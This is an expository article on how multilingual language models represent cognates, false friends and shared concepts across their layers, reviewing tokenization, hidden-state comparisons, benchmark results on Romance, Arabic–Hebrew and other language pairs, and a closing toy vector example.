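# How language models represent concepts and related word forms across languages, layer by layer

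## Cognates, tokens and layers

A multilingual language model is a computer program that continues text in many languages. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it until it becomes good at predicting which piece of text comes next. It can then translate, answer questions or hold a conversation. The training text is usually divided unevenly among languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studies Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. English makes up 89.70% of the roughly two trillion pieces of text these models were trained on, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, yet the models can handle both German and Chinese.

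Researchers still disagree about how language models handle multiple languages, and much of the disagreement concerns single words. When a multilingual model processes Italian "libro", Spanish "libro", French "livre" and English "book", it may at some point represent all four as one concept, or it may keep separate representations that behave alike. It also has to retain each word's spelling, grammatical ending and language, because it uses them later to write an answer.

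The Romance languages are a natural test case because so many of their words look alike. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, cite an older count that found up to 85% of Spanish and Portuguese vocabulary is related, and the sentence "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week) is correct in both. But two words may get similar representations only because they look alike. No published study appears to follow Italian, Spanish and French words through a model while separating the effects of shared spelling and shared meaning, so conclusions about them rest partly on inference from Dutch, German, Chinese and other languages.

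### Form and meaning

Cognates are words in different languages that descend from the same ancestor word. Italian "libro", Spanish "libro" and French "livre" all come from Latin "liber" and still mean book. But cognates can differ in both spelling and meaning. Dinu, Uban and colleagues (2026) give the example of Romanian "genunchi" (knee) and Spanish "hinojo", which a speaker of either language would hardly recognize as related, in *Measuring cross-language intelligibility between Romance languages with computational tools*. Fourrier and Montariol (2022) point out in *Caveats of Measuring Semantic Change of Cognates and Borrowings* that Latin "cattus" (cat) became French "chat", but also a Romanian word for handcuff.

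A loanword is a word that a language borrowed at some point in its history. English took "window" from Old Norse, and French took "blanc" (white) from Franconian although Latin already had "albus". Haspelmath gives both examples in *Lexical borrowing* and warns that linguists can identify loanwords but can never establish that a word is not one. English "dish" looks native and has relatives across the Germanic languages, yet its West Germanic ancestor came from Latin "discus".

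Researchers disagree on how to distinguish cognates from loanwords. Fourrier and Montariol treat English "cat" as a borrowing in relation to French "chat", because English does not descend from Latin. Dinu and colleagues also count as cognates words that several languages borrowed from one source, such as French "sucre" and Spanish "azúcar" (sugar), both from Arabic. Psycholinguists use the term more loosely still, and tend to apply it to any pair of words with matching form and meaning. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) follow this usage in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, where they call Dutch and English "winter" cognates. The distinction matters less for a language model than for a historian, because the model receives strings of characters, and etymology can affect it only through the resulting similarities in form and use.

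False friends are words that look the same or nearly the same in two languages but differ in meaning. Those with identical spelling are also called interlingual homographs. For example, "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish. Broz (2008), in *Diachronic Investigations of False Friends*, uses this pair to illustrate chance false friends, whose histories are unrelated.

"Largo" is both a cognate and a false friend in Italian and Spanish. "Una strada larga" is a wide street in Italian, while "una calle larga" is a long street in Spanish, according to the language-learning site Llexi's *Romance Language Comparison*. Both adjectives descend from Latin "largus", which according to Dinu and colleagues meant abundant. Some pairs are false friends only part of the time. According to Lancaster University's *Comparison of Italian and Spanish*, Italian "pesca" usually means peach but can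 mean fishing, while Spanish "pesca" always means fishing.

One more set completes the picture. The words for butterfly are "farfalla" in Italian, "mariposa" in Spanish and "papillon" in French, three forms that no reader would connect. Form and meaning can therefore vary separately:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same or similar form** | libro / libro / livre (book) | burro (butter) / burro (donkey); largo (wide) / largo (long) |
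| **Different form** | farfalla / mariposa / papillon (butterfly) | libro (book) / mariposa (butterfly) |

An experiment needs the bottom right cell as a baseline, because it shows how similar two words are inside a model when nothing links them.

Both axes are really matters of degree. Dinu and colleagues, who want to predict how well speakers of one Romance language understand another, score them separately. Their form similarity, here $F$, starts from the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into the other, scaled by word length. "Libro" becomes "livre" with two changes in five letters, which gives 0.6. "Farfalla" becomes "mariposa" with five changes in eight, which still gives 0.375, a reminder that unrelated words share letters too. Their meaning similarity, $M$, comes from vectors that a separate program has learned from the contexts in which words occur. They then combine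 the two into a single index $D$:

$$D = F M \cdot \frac{(1 - F) + (1 - M)}{1 - F M}$$

When a pair is identical in form or meaning, the index equals its score on the other. A pair that scores 0.5 on both gets a lower index, about 0.33. The index describes an idealised human reader, not a language model, but it treats similarity of form and similarity of meaning as separate quantities, whereas a single similarity score taken from inside a model combines them.

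### From text to vectors and back

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Before training, the developers fix a vocabulary of tokens (32,000 for Llama 2), and a program called a tokenizer splits every text into tokens from that list. A common word often has its own token, while a rarer one is split into several. The splits below are invented for illustration, since real tokenizers differ. Capitals stand for a concept rather than any word for it, a convention that *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) also uses.

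| Concept | Italian | Spanish | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK | libro | libro | liv + re | book |
| BUTTERFLY | far + falla | mari + posa | papillon | butter + fly |

In this made-up vocabulary, "libro" is one token and its French cognate is two, and the English word for butterfly begins with the token for butter, which gives the model no useful information about insects. Inflected forms can differ too, since a tokenizer might keep "libro" whole but split its plural "libri" in two. Real vocabularies also split words like this. Dumas and colleagues report that in the Llama 2 vocabulary, French "nuage" (cloud) starts with the token "nu". Wendler and colleagues picked everyday concepts for which Chinese has a single-token word, and found that only 55% of the French words for them were single tokens, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones.

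The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Training sets the values in this table, and they stay fixed afterwards. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 model and 8,192 in the largest. The embedding of the token at position $i$, written $h_i^{(0)}$, is the starting point for the model's layers.

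From there the vector passes through a series of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 2 model and 80 in the largest. After each layer the model holds a new version of the vector, called the hidden state. Layer $j$ computes it as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $f_j$ is the layer's computation. It consists of an attention step, which draws in information from the tokens up to and including position $i$, and a further transformation applied to each position separately. Each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, so information from the embedding can persist for many layers unless a later one cancels it. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. So when a word consists of several tokens, only the last one's hidden state can depend on the whole word, which is why Dumas and colleagues look there for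 the model's representation of the word.

After the last layer, number $m$, comes the unembedding, which turns the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. The model multiplies the vector by a matrix $U$ that has one row for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score $s_t$ for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$s_t = U_t \cdot h_i^{(m)}, \qquad P(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{s_{t'}}}$$

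A token scores high when the hidden state points in the direction of that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so researchers can also apply this matrix to a middle layer's hidden state and see which token scores highest, a method called the logit lens.

The last hidden state at the position of "libro" is used to predict what comes after "libro". If a prompt asks for the French translation of "cloud", the model represents "cloud" at that word's position and predicts the French word at the final position of the prompt. Studies differ in which of the two positions they examine, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

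### What shared tokens do to a comparison

In a model such as Llama 2, Italian "burro" (butter) and Spanish "burro" (donkey) start as the same vector because the embedding table has one row per token, regardless of language. Any later difference between their hidden states must come from the preceding words. "Farfalla" and "mariposa", the Italian and Spanish words for butterfly, start from different rows, so if their hidden states grow alike, the layers must have brought them together. Italian and Spanish "libro" (book) start out identical and should end up close on almost any theory. Finding them close at layer 10 or layer 20 is therefore compatible with the model having a shared concept BOOK, but equally compatible with the layers having done nothing about meaning.

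Škrjanec and colleagues showed directly that words can have similar vectors across languages because of the vocabulary alone. They trained models on Dutch and English and controlled which identically spelled words shared one embedding across both languages and which had a separate embedding for each. They then compared each word's vector in Dutch sentences with its vector in English sentences, at layer 12. Words with a shared embedding had similar vectors whether or not their meanings matched, so a false friend like "brand" (fire in Dutch) behaved much like a true equivalent. The models were tiny by current standards, trained on about 400 million tokens, and a larger one may separate the two meanings better.

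Fourrier and Montariol reached a compatible result on Romance words with an existing model, mBERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. They compared word vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. French and Spanish cognates that had kept the same meaning averaged 0.84, and those whose meanings had drifted apart averaged 0.79, with a spread of 0.08 to 0.09 within each group. The gap is small, which may be partly due to the measurement. The "drifted" group contains every pair whose English dictionary glosses differ, presumably including near-synonyms. Vectors from such models also tend to point in roughly similar directions regardless of the word, which is why Škrjanec and colleagues standardised theirs first.

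Word pairs that share only meaning or only spelling can therefore separate the explanations. Italian "farfalla" and Spanish "mariposa" both mean "butterfly", so they test for shared meaning without help from spelling. "Burro" means "butter" in Italian and "donkey" in Spanish, so it tests the effect of spelling alone. Psychologists use the same contrast to study bilinguals, who read cognates faster than matched control words but show no such advantage for false friends.

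Many studies of language models exclude words whose tokens overlap across languages. Wendler and colleagues dropped every word that began with the same token as its English translation, since otherwise they could not have told which language the model was about to write. This left 115 Russian words, 104 German and only 56 French, probably because French and English share so much spelling. Dumas and colleagues likewise made sure that no two of the word sets they compared shared a token. The precaution is sound, but it means that some of the most careful evidence for shared concepts is least informative about the words that look most alike in Italian, Spanish and French.

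### Three accounts of what happens in between

Studies test three broad possibilities. The simplest is that a model keeps separate representations for each language. It would then have no shared concept BOOK, only separate Italian, Spanish and French ones, and to translate it would have to learn a mapping for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues formulate this as the hypothesis that a concept is always entangled with its language, so changing the language of a hidden state would also change the concept.

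A second possibility is that the model translates its input into a dominant language, processes it in that language and translates the result back. This language is usually called a pivot, and for most models the candidate is English. Wendler and colleagues quote an Estonian news report according to which the machine "thinks in English" and switches to Estonian at the last moment. But Martins and Dunn cite work by Zhao and colleagues on a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, in which Chinese became the pivot for all languages. This suggests that the model uses whichever language is most common in its training text for the middle of the computation.

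On the third account a hidden state is a sum of two parts, one for the concept and one for the language:

$$z = z_{\text{concept}} + z_{\text{language}}$$

Dumas and colleagues offer this formula as an example of a representation in which concept and language could vary independently. They add the condition that the two parts lie in orthogonal subspaces, so that changing one leaves the other unchanged. If "libro" in Italian is $z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\text{Italian}}$ and "libro" in Spanish is $z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\text{Spanish}}$, then the difference between them is $z_{\text{Italian}} - z_{\text{Spanish}}$. The formula predicts the same difference between "farfalla" and "mariposa", although the first pair shares its spelling and the second does not. Averaging the vectors for BOOK over many languages should also preserve the concept part and blur only the language part. If concept and language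 were entangled, the model could not use the average. Dumas and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observing what changes.

The second and third accounts are hard to tell apart. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts with a bias towards English, because English dominated the training data. Such a concept vector would lie nearer to the English token "book" than to "livre", so its nearest word would be English, just as it would be if the model had translated. Telling the accounts apart requires evidence about how the model uses the vector, as well as which word it is nearest to.

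Martins and Dunn report that the language of a sentence is recoverable at every layer of a small Llama model. This counts against the idea that some layers carry no language information, but it is compatible with a shared concept part, since the formula has a language term at every layer. The formula has no term for word form. Italian "libri" and Spanish "libros" are both BOOK in the plural, one marked with "-i" and the other with "-s", and a model that writes correct Italian has to represent the plural somewhere. The formula doesn't specify whether that would be a third component or whether the languages share it.

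## Tests of output: cognates and false friends

The simplest way to test how a model handles words like "libro" or "burro" is to ask it questions about them and count the right answers. Psychologists have long run similar tests on bilingual people, and their results suggest that shared spelling should help a model with cognates and hinder it with false friends.

### Bilingual readers

Most of the human evidence comes from the lexical decision task, in which participants press a button to indicate whether a string of letters is a word in a given language. Bilinguals usually accept cognates faster than control words, which exist in only one of their languages. Psychologists call this the cognate facilitation effect. Bilinguals accept false friends about as fast as control words, or more slowly.

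Vanlangendonck, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Mixing the stimulus list in bilingual lexical decision*, gave an English lexical decision task to 33 native speakers of Dutch. The first session contained English words and invented non-words. In the second, Dutch words replaced half of the non-words, and participants had to answer "no" to them. The mean response times, in milliseconds, were:

| | English words only | Dutch words mixed in |
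|---|---|---|
| Identically spelled cognates (film) | 609 | 628 |
| False friends (room, Dutch for cream) | 641 | 644 |
| English control words | 634 | 608 |

Responses to cognates were 25 milliseconds faster than responses to control words in the first session and 20 milliseconds slower in the second. Responses to false friends did not differ reliably from those to control words at first, but were clearly slower once Dutch words appeared. Cognates with slightly different spellings, like "tomaat" and "tomato", matched the control words in both sessions.

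The usual explanation is that a string of letters activates its readings in both languages at once. When the list is all English, the Dutch reading of "film" also supports a "yes". When Dutch words require a "no", that reading favours the wrong answer. *The cognate facilitation effect in bilingual lexical decision* likewise reports that a 31-millisecond advantage for cognates disappeared in a version that included Dutch words.

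Part of the effect of cognates and false friends comes from the decision readers are asked to make, not from their knowledge of the word. Poort and Rodd (2019), in *Towards a distributed connectionist account of cognates and interlingual homographs*, gave Dutch-English bilinguals a task that requires meaning, such as deciding whether "angel" (Dutch for an insect's sting) is related to "heaven". False friends slowed responses by 39 milliseconds, and cognates did not speed them up. Dutch still had an influence, since reading a cognate in a Dutch sentence 15 minutes earlier sped up the English response, while reading a false friend slowed it. Duyck, Van Assche and colleagues (2007), in *Visual Word Recognition by Bilinguals in a Sentence Context*, report that a surrounding sentence may change such effects but does not remove them.

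### Word pairs without a sentence

A language model runs every token through the same number of layers, so it has no reaction time to measure, and researchers count correct answers instead. In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) collected 420 word pairs for each of English–Spanish, English–French and English–German. The pairs are cognates, false friends (some with slightly different spellings) or "non-cognates", which are translations with unrelated forms, like English "pot" and Spanish "olla". They tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

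In the first task the model saw eight solved examples and then had to label a new pair True if the words had the same meaning and False if not. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Cognates | Non-cognates | False friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 99 | 65 | 37 |
| Llama 3 | 95 | 72 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 94 | 72 | 29 |
| BLOOMZ | 22 | 10 | 90 |

Guessing would score 50%. BLOOMZ did well on false friends only because it labelled most pairs False. Llama 2 had the most balanced scores, with 83% on cognates and 55% on false friends.

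The clearest result was for identically spelled words, where Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral got all the English–Spanish cognates right but at most 4% of the false friends. A rule that equal spelling means equal meaning would score almost the same. Where the spellings differed slightly, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 still got 98 to 99% of the cognates right, and their score on false friends rose to about 39%. They may have used some knowledge of meaning, or the false friends may have looked less alike than the cognates.

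However, the lists contain no pairs like "libro" and "mariposa", which differ in both form and meaning, so False is the right answer only for false friends. A model that leaned towards True for any pair would also do well on cognates and badly on false friends. The non-cognates partly address this problem, since True is the right answer for them too and the models gave it less often than for cognates. Shared spelling therefore did raise the number of True answers. Some of the labels are also debatable. The list treats "blank" and Spanish "blanco" as false friends because "blanco" can mean a target, but Spanish speakers also call an empty page "en blanco".

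In the second task, models chose the meaning of a single word. For Spanish "embarazada", the options were definitions of "pregnant" and "embarrassed". Llama 3.1 did best, with 65% overall, and scores were similar for cognates and false friends. Tanwar and colleagues also checked whether success on this task was related to success on the word pairs. Knowing the result on one task barely reduced uncertainty about the other, measured as entropy ($H(Y \mid X) \approx H(Y)$). They concluded that the models judge word pairs mainly by spelling, not meaning.

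That conclusion seems too strong given the scores on English words. Llama 3.1 chose the right meaning for about 73% of the Spanish words but only 56% of the English ones. Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, scored 20% on English words, when guessing would give 50%. These models are unlikely to know English words least well, so the question format or the scoring probably lowered the results. A noisy test of meaning would show little connection to the word-pair task even if the models used meaning in that task.

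The third task placed a false friend from one language in a sentence from the other. In one English sentence, a "balón" (Spanish for ball) floats into the sky, where the context calls for a balloon. Two linguists classified Llama 3.1's free-text answers. For Spanish, French and German words in English sentences, the model gave the English meaning in 60 to 69% of cases, which fitted the context. For English words in foreign sentences, it also gave the English meaning in 62% of cases, although the context called for the meaning in the sentence's language. This looks more like a preference for English than a use of context, though the model did give more fitting answers when the sentence narrowed down the meaning more tightly.

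### The same word in two sentences

In 2024, Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Thank You, Stingray*, had introduced a test that makes it easier to distinguish reliance on form from a preference for one language. Its name, StingrayBench, comes from "pagi", which means morning in Indonesian and stingray in Tagalog. The model sees one sentence in each language, both containing the shared word, and has to choose which one makes sense, or both. The benchmark has no Romance languages, but Italian and Spanish "burro" can show how it works. These sentences are invented for illustration:

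| Italian sentence | Spanish sentence | Answer from spelling alone | Answer from a preference for Italian | Answer from meaning and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spalmo il burro sul pane (I spread the butter on the bread) | Unto el burro en el pan (I spread the donkey on the bread) | both | Italian | Italian |
| Cavalco il burro (I ride the butter) | Monto en el burro (I ride on the donkey) | both | Italian | Spanish |

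A model that equates false friends because of their spelling accepts both sentences each time. A model that always picks the Italian sentence gets the first item right and the second wrong, so the test needs both directions. With a cognate like "libro", where both sentences make sense, a model that relies on spelling gives the same answer as one that understands the word.

StingrayBench has 705 items, 259 with cognates and 446 with false friends, in English–German, Indonesian–Malay, Indonesian–Tagalog and Chinese–Japanese. A second, easier task asks whether a given sentence uses the word correctly. Cahyawijaya and colleagues combined a model's accuracies in the two languages, $a_1$ and $a_2$, into a comprehension score:

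$$C = \sqrt{\frac{a_1^2 + a_2^2}{2}}$$

This score favours models that do much better in one language than the other. A model with perfect accuracy in one language and none in the other gets 0.71, while one with 50% in each gets 0.5, so the researchers also reported a separate measure of bias. Several models, including GPT-4o mini, scored 0.9 or more on cognates, but most scored close to chance on false friends. The models did worse on Indonesian–Malay than on Indonesian–Tagalog, even though training data usually contains less Tagalog than Malay, and larger models did not improve on the Malay pairs. The researchers suspected that very similar languages are harder to keep apart. If so, Italian and Spanish may also be difficult, even though models are trained on far more text in both.

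Newer models do better, at least in another pair of languages. In *When Similar Means Different*, Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026) tested 16 models on Arabic and Hebrew, which share many roots but use different scripts. The root l-ḥ-m, for instance, gives the Hebrew word for bread and the Arabic word for meat, and the Arabic word for autumn resembles the Hebrew word for winter. Their benchmark, SemCog Bench, has 858 cognates with the same meaning, 364 false friends and 636 loanwords like "sushi". It counts the words for bread and meat as false friends, although they are historically cognates.

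One task asks the model to classify a pair as cognates, false friends or loanwords. The other uses sentences in the same way as StingrayBench. Guessing gives about 33% on either task, and some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Classifying: cognates | Classifying: false friends | Sentences: cognates | Sentences: false friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 47 | 89 | 58 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87 | 48 | 92 | 51 |
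| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 39 | 91 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 71 | 95 | 36 |
| Jais 2 8B | 96 | 8 | 34 | 30 |

The best models score well above chance on false friends in sentences, but at least 30 points lower than they do on cognates. When Liang and colleagues left out loanwords, Qwen3.6-Plus classified 77% of the remaining pairs correctly, while answering "cognate" every time would score 70%. It got 94% of the cognates and 36% of the false friends right. A much simpler program, which compared word vectors learned from context, got about 62% of each right.

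Liang and colleagues attribute the errors to reliance on surface similarity, but Arabic and Hebrew words share no letters, so shared tokens can hardly be the cause. Either the models have learned which Arabic and Hebrew forms correspond, or they tend to answer "cognate" when unsure. Rewriting the words in Latin letters makes the resemblance visible, but lowered classification accuracy by 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 33 for Llama 3.3, perhaps because models rarely see either language written that way. Adding example sentences raised accuracy by 10 points for GPT-5.4 and 15 for GPT-4o, but lowered it by 13 for the smaller Aya 23.

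Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. A second linguist who checked a sample of cognates and false friends disagreed with the first on 15% of the pairs, nearly always about which of the two labels applied. The cross-script results also have a parallel in people. Poort and Rodd cite a study in which Arabic–Hebrew bilinguals judged whether pairs of Hebrew words were related. They were more accurate, and marginally faster, when the pair included a cognate that sounded like its Arabic counterpart, even though the two languages use different scripts.

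### Why an answer does not reveal a layer

A model's answer comes from the last layer at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show at which layer the two meanings of "burro" separated. A model that correctly rejects the Spanish sentence about spreading a donkey on bread may have used the preceding words to separate them at layer 5 or at layer 30. The meanings might not even have separated at the position of "burro", because the model could have rejected the whole sentence as unlikely Spanish. It could also have memorised that "burro" means donkey in Spanish. StingrayBench drew partly on Wiktionary's lists of false friends, which models have probably seen in training.

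A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model also has to understand the question, compare the options and produce the right letter. On the Arabic–Hebrew sentences, DictaLM 2.0, a Hebrew model, scored about a third on every type of word, and its accuracy did not change when Liang and colleagues rewrote the words in another script. A program that always picked the same letter would get the same scores, so they don't show which concepts the model has. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 92% of the cognates when classifying pairs, but got only 32% of the cognate items right in sentences.

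Human readers' responses also depend on the task. The Dutch participants presumably still knew what "film" meant in the second session, when they began responding more slowly to cognates than to control words. A model's answers also cannot show whether it confuses two meanings because the words share an embedding. Škrjanec and colleagues addressed that question by training models with and without shared embeddings.

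### Answers in the wrong language

A model can also express the right meaning in the wrong language, which researchers call language confusion. *OLA* (2026) summarises earlier work by Marchisio and colleagues, who found that models sometimes switch to an undesired language for a whole response, a sentence or a single word, even when the prompt specifies which language to use.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT often answered Malay questions in Indonesian, a closely related language. Such answers can be correct, which suggests that a model can choose the wrong language even when it handles the meaning correctly. According to *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), this confusion is more common in languages with little training text. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) compared how several models confuse pairs of languages and found similar patterns mainly within model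 families, such as the different sizes of Gemma 3.

When a model slips into the wrong language, a token from the correct language is usually among its top choices. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave substantial probability to a token from another language. That token was the model's first choice 57% of the time, but a token from the correct language was among the top three in 99% of cases. The paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted language families. This would be harder to apply between Italian and Spanish, which share tokens such as "libro". Some whole sentences are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, so the output does not always show which language the model was writing.

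## Distances between hidden states

Researchers can compare a model's hidden states directly to look for the layer at which its representations of two words or sentences become similar. The results seem to conflict, since several studies find translations closest together in the middle layers, while Martins and Dunn find that sentences group by language at every layer. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers prepared the vectors before comparing them.

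### Cosine similarity, averages and centroids

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Its lowest value is −1, when the vectors point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

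A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so there is no simple way to compare them token by token. Most studies average the hidden states of all $n$ tokens in the sentence at layer $j$, which gives one vector per sentence:

$$\bar{h}^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(j)}$$

The alternative to averaging the tokens' hidden states is to take only the last token's. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tried both when computing vectors that push a model from one language towards another, and averaging consistently worked better.

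Averaging many sentence vectors from one language gives that language's centroid. If the sentences cover many topics, their differences in content largely cancel out, leaving what sentences in that language have in common. A researcher can then find which language's centroid is nearest to a new sentence's vector.

The first comparisons of this kind used encoder models such as mBERT, which read a whole sentence at once and are used to analyse text rather than continue it. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin recount in *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) that Pires and colleagues found in 2019 that an encoder trained on a task in one language also improved at it in others. Wu and Dredze found in the same year that the gains were larger between languages with similar vocabulary and structure. In 2020, Rama and colleagues compared mBERT's vectors for word lists in 100 languages and found that distance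 on the language family tree best predicted distance between vectors. Muller and colleagues (2021) described such models as "first align, then predict", a phrase that Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues take up in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025). Chang and colleagues showed in 2022 that different languages occupy similar linear subspaces, meaning that their vectors vary along much the same directions (recounted in Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, 2026).

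### Sentences that group by language

Martins and Dunn studied Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. They took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At every layer they averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens, standardised the averages, and measured the cosine distance from each sentence to the centroid of each language. They reasoned that if a layer represented only content, the three versions of a sentence would be equally far from any given centroid.

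Instead, nearly every sentence was closest to the centroid of its own language. The percentages were:

| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The lowest figure at any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2. Results for TED talk transcripts were similar, with at least 92% at every layer. The Spanish and Portuguese sentences were much closer to each other than to the French ones, and their clusters overlapped a little at layer 8.

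Martins and Dunn also trained a classifier on sentence vectors, using 5,000 sentences from each of about 200 languages. They report its F-score, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that language that are right. A perfect score is 1. The average over all languages was 0.91 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88. Italian rose from 0.91 at layer 1 to 0.96 at layers 9 and 10, so if anything it was easier to recognise in the middle of the model. Galician and Asturian, close relatives of Portuguese and Spanish, scored between 0.84 and 0.89.

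These results show that the sentence vectors carry information about language at every layer. Martins and Dunn also call language the major factor organising the vectors, even when content is the same. The centroid test can't establish that, because it never compares a sentence with its own translation. The paper describes such a comparison in one passage, but its tables report distances to centroids.

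### Sentences that could be Spanish or Portuguese

Martins and Dunn also tested sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. They adapted 70 of them from news sites, ten for each of seven grammatical constructions, and native speakers from Spain, Mexico and Brazil confirmed that they were ambiguous. (The published percentages fit 71 strings.) Without context, the strings were nearest to the following centroids, in per cent. The last column shows how many of the same strings were nearest to Portuguese when they followed a clearly Portuguese sentence:

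| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French | Portuguese, after a Portuguese sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 17 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 77 | 23 | 0 | 100 |
| 11 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 87 |
| 14 | 0 | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 32 | 68 | 3 |

Martins and Dunn conclude that the strings start out nearer to Portuguese and drift towards Spanish from layer 4, and so are less ambiguous to the model than to people. However, most strings were back near Portuguese at layer 8. At layer 15 all of them were nearest to French, which none of them could be, even when they followed a Portuguese or Spanish sentence. The language centroids come from parliamentary speeches, while the strings are short, news-like sentences, so distances in the last layers may reflect length or style more than language. The drift is most credible at layers 4 to 7 and 11 to 13, where strings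 that followed a Portuguese sentence were still mostly near the Portuguese centroid.

Martins and Dunn also measured how far context moves a string's representation. They placed a Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each string and left that sentence's tokens out of the average. French context moved the strings furthest, as expected, and Portuguese context moved them further than Spanish context did. The movements were smaller in the first and last layers. Martins and Dunn then looked at the 100 numbers in the vector that were most informative about language. In several early and middle layers, Portuguese and French context changed these numbers more than the rest, while Spanish context mostly did not. They take this as a sign that the strings were already represented as nearly Spanish and so had less far to move.

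Layer 8 doesn't fit that explanation. Most strings started nearer to Portuguese at that layer, yet Portuguese context still moved them further towards the Portuguese centroid than Spanish context moved them towards the Spanish one (0.65 against 0.52 standard deviations). The choice of context sentences may also matter. In the published examples, the Portuguese sentence is always "Comuniquei-o ontem a respeito disso" (I informed him about this yesterday), and the Spanish one is the much shorter "No hay escapatoria" (there's no way out).

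### Translations that lie closest in the middle

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states for English multiple-choice questions and those for their translations into five languages. In Qwen-3-32B, the similarity was near 0.99 for Spanish and French from layer 6 to layer 55. It reached 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. After layer 55 the values fell slightly. In BLOOM-7.1B, an older multilingual model, they were 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers and then dropped sharply, to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. Tamo and colleagues conclude that early layers bring the languages into a shared space, middle layers work on the task there, and late layers prepare the output in a particular language.

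Other studies find a similar pattern across layers. Wilie and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of sentence vectors from Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, using a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. At layers 0 and 32, sentences from 31 languages formed clusters that barely overlapped. At layer 16, many of the clusters mixed, such as French with Chinese, although some languages with little training text stayed apart. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) applied four methods to the same model and found language-specific information concentrated in the later layers.

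High cosines do not necessarily mean that a model has captured the meaning of the sentences, however. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, Sakajo and colleagues found cosines close to 0.9 between English and every other language they tested, including Jinghpaw, which the models handle very poorly. Gemma's translations from Jinghpaw into English scored 1.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that runs from 0 to 100, while its translations from German scored 35. Much of the similarity between the Jinghpaw and English sentences must therefore come from something other than shared meaning.

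### A toy example

A small calculation shows how the same vectors can support both sets of results. Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers for the concept and two for the language. BOOK is (1, 0) and LEMON is (0, 1), while Italian is (2, 0) and Spanish is (0, 2). Joining them gives four vectors:

| | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BOOK | libro: (1, 0, 2, 0) | libro: (1, 0, 0, 2) |
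| LEMON | limone: (0, 1, 2, 0) | limón: (0, 1, 0, 2) |

Each vector has length $\sqrt{5}$, so the cosine between the two words for BOOK is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{5} \cdot \sqrt{5}} = \frac{1}{5} = 0.2$$

and the cosine between Italian "libro" and "limone" is $4/5 = 0.8$. Judged by these numbers, the model groups words by language and hardly represents the shared concept at all.

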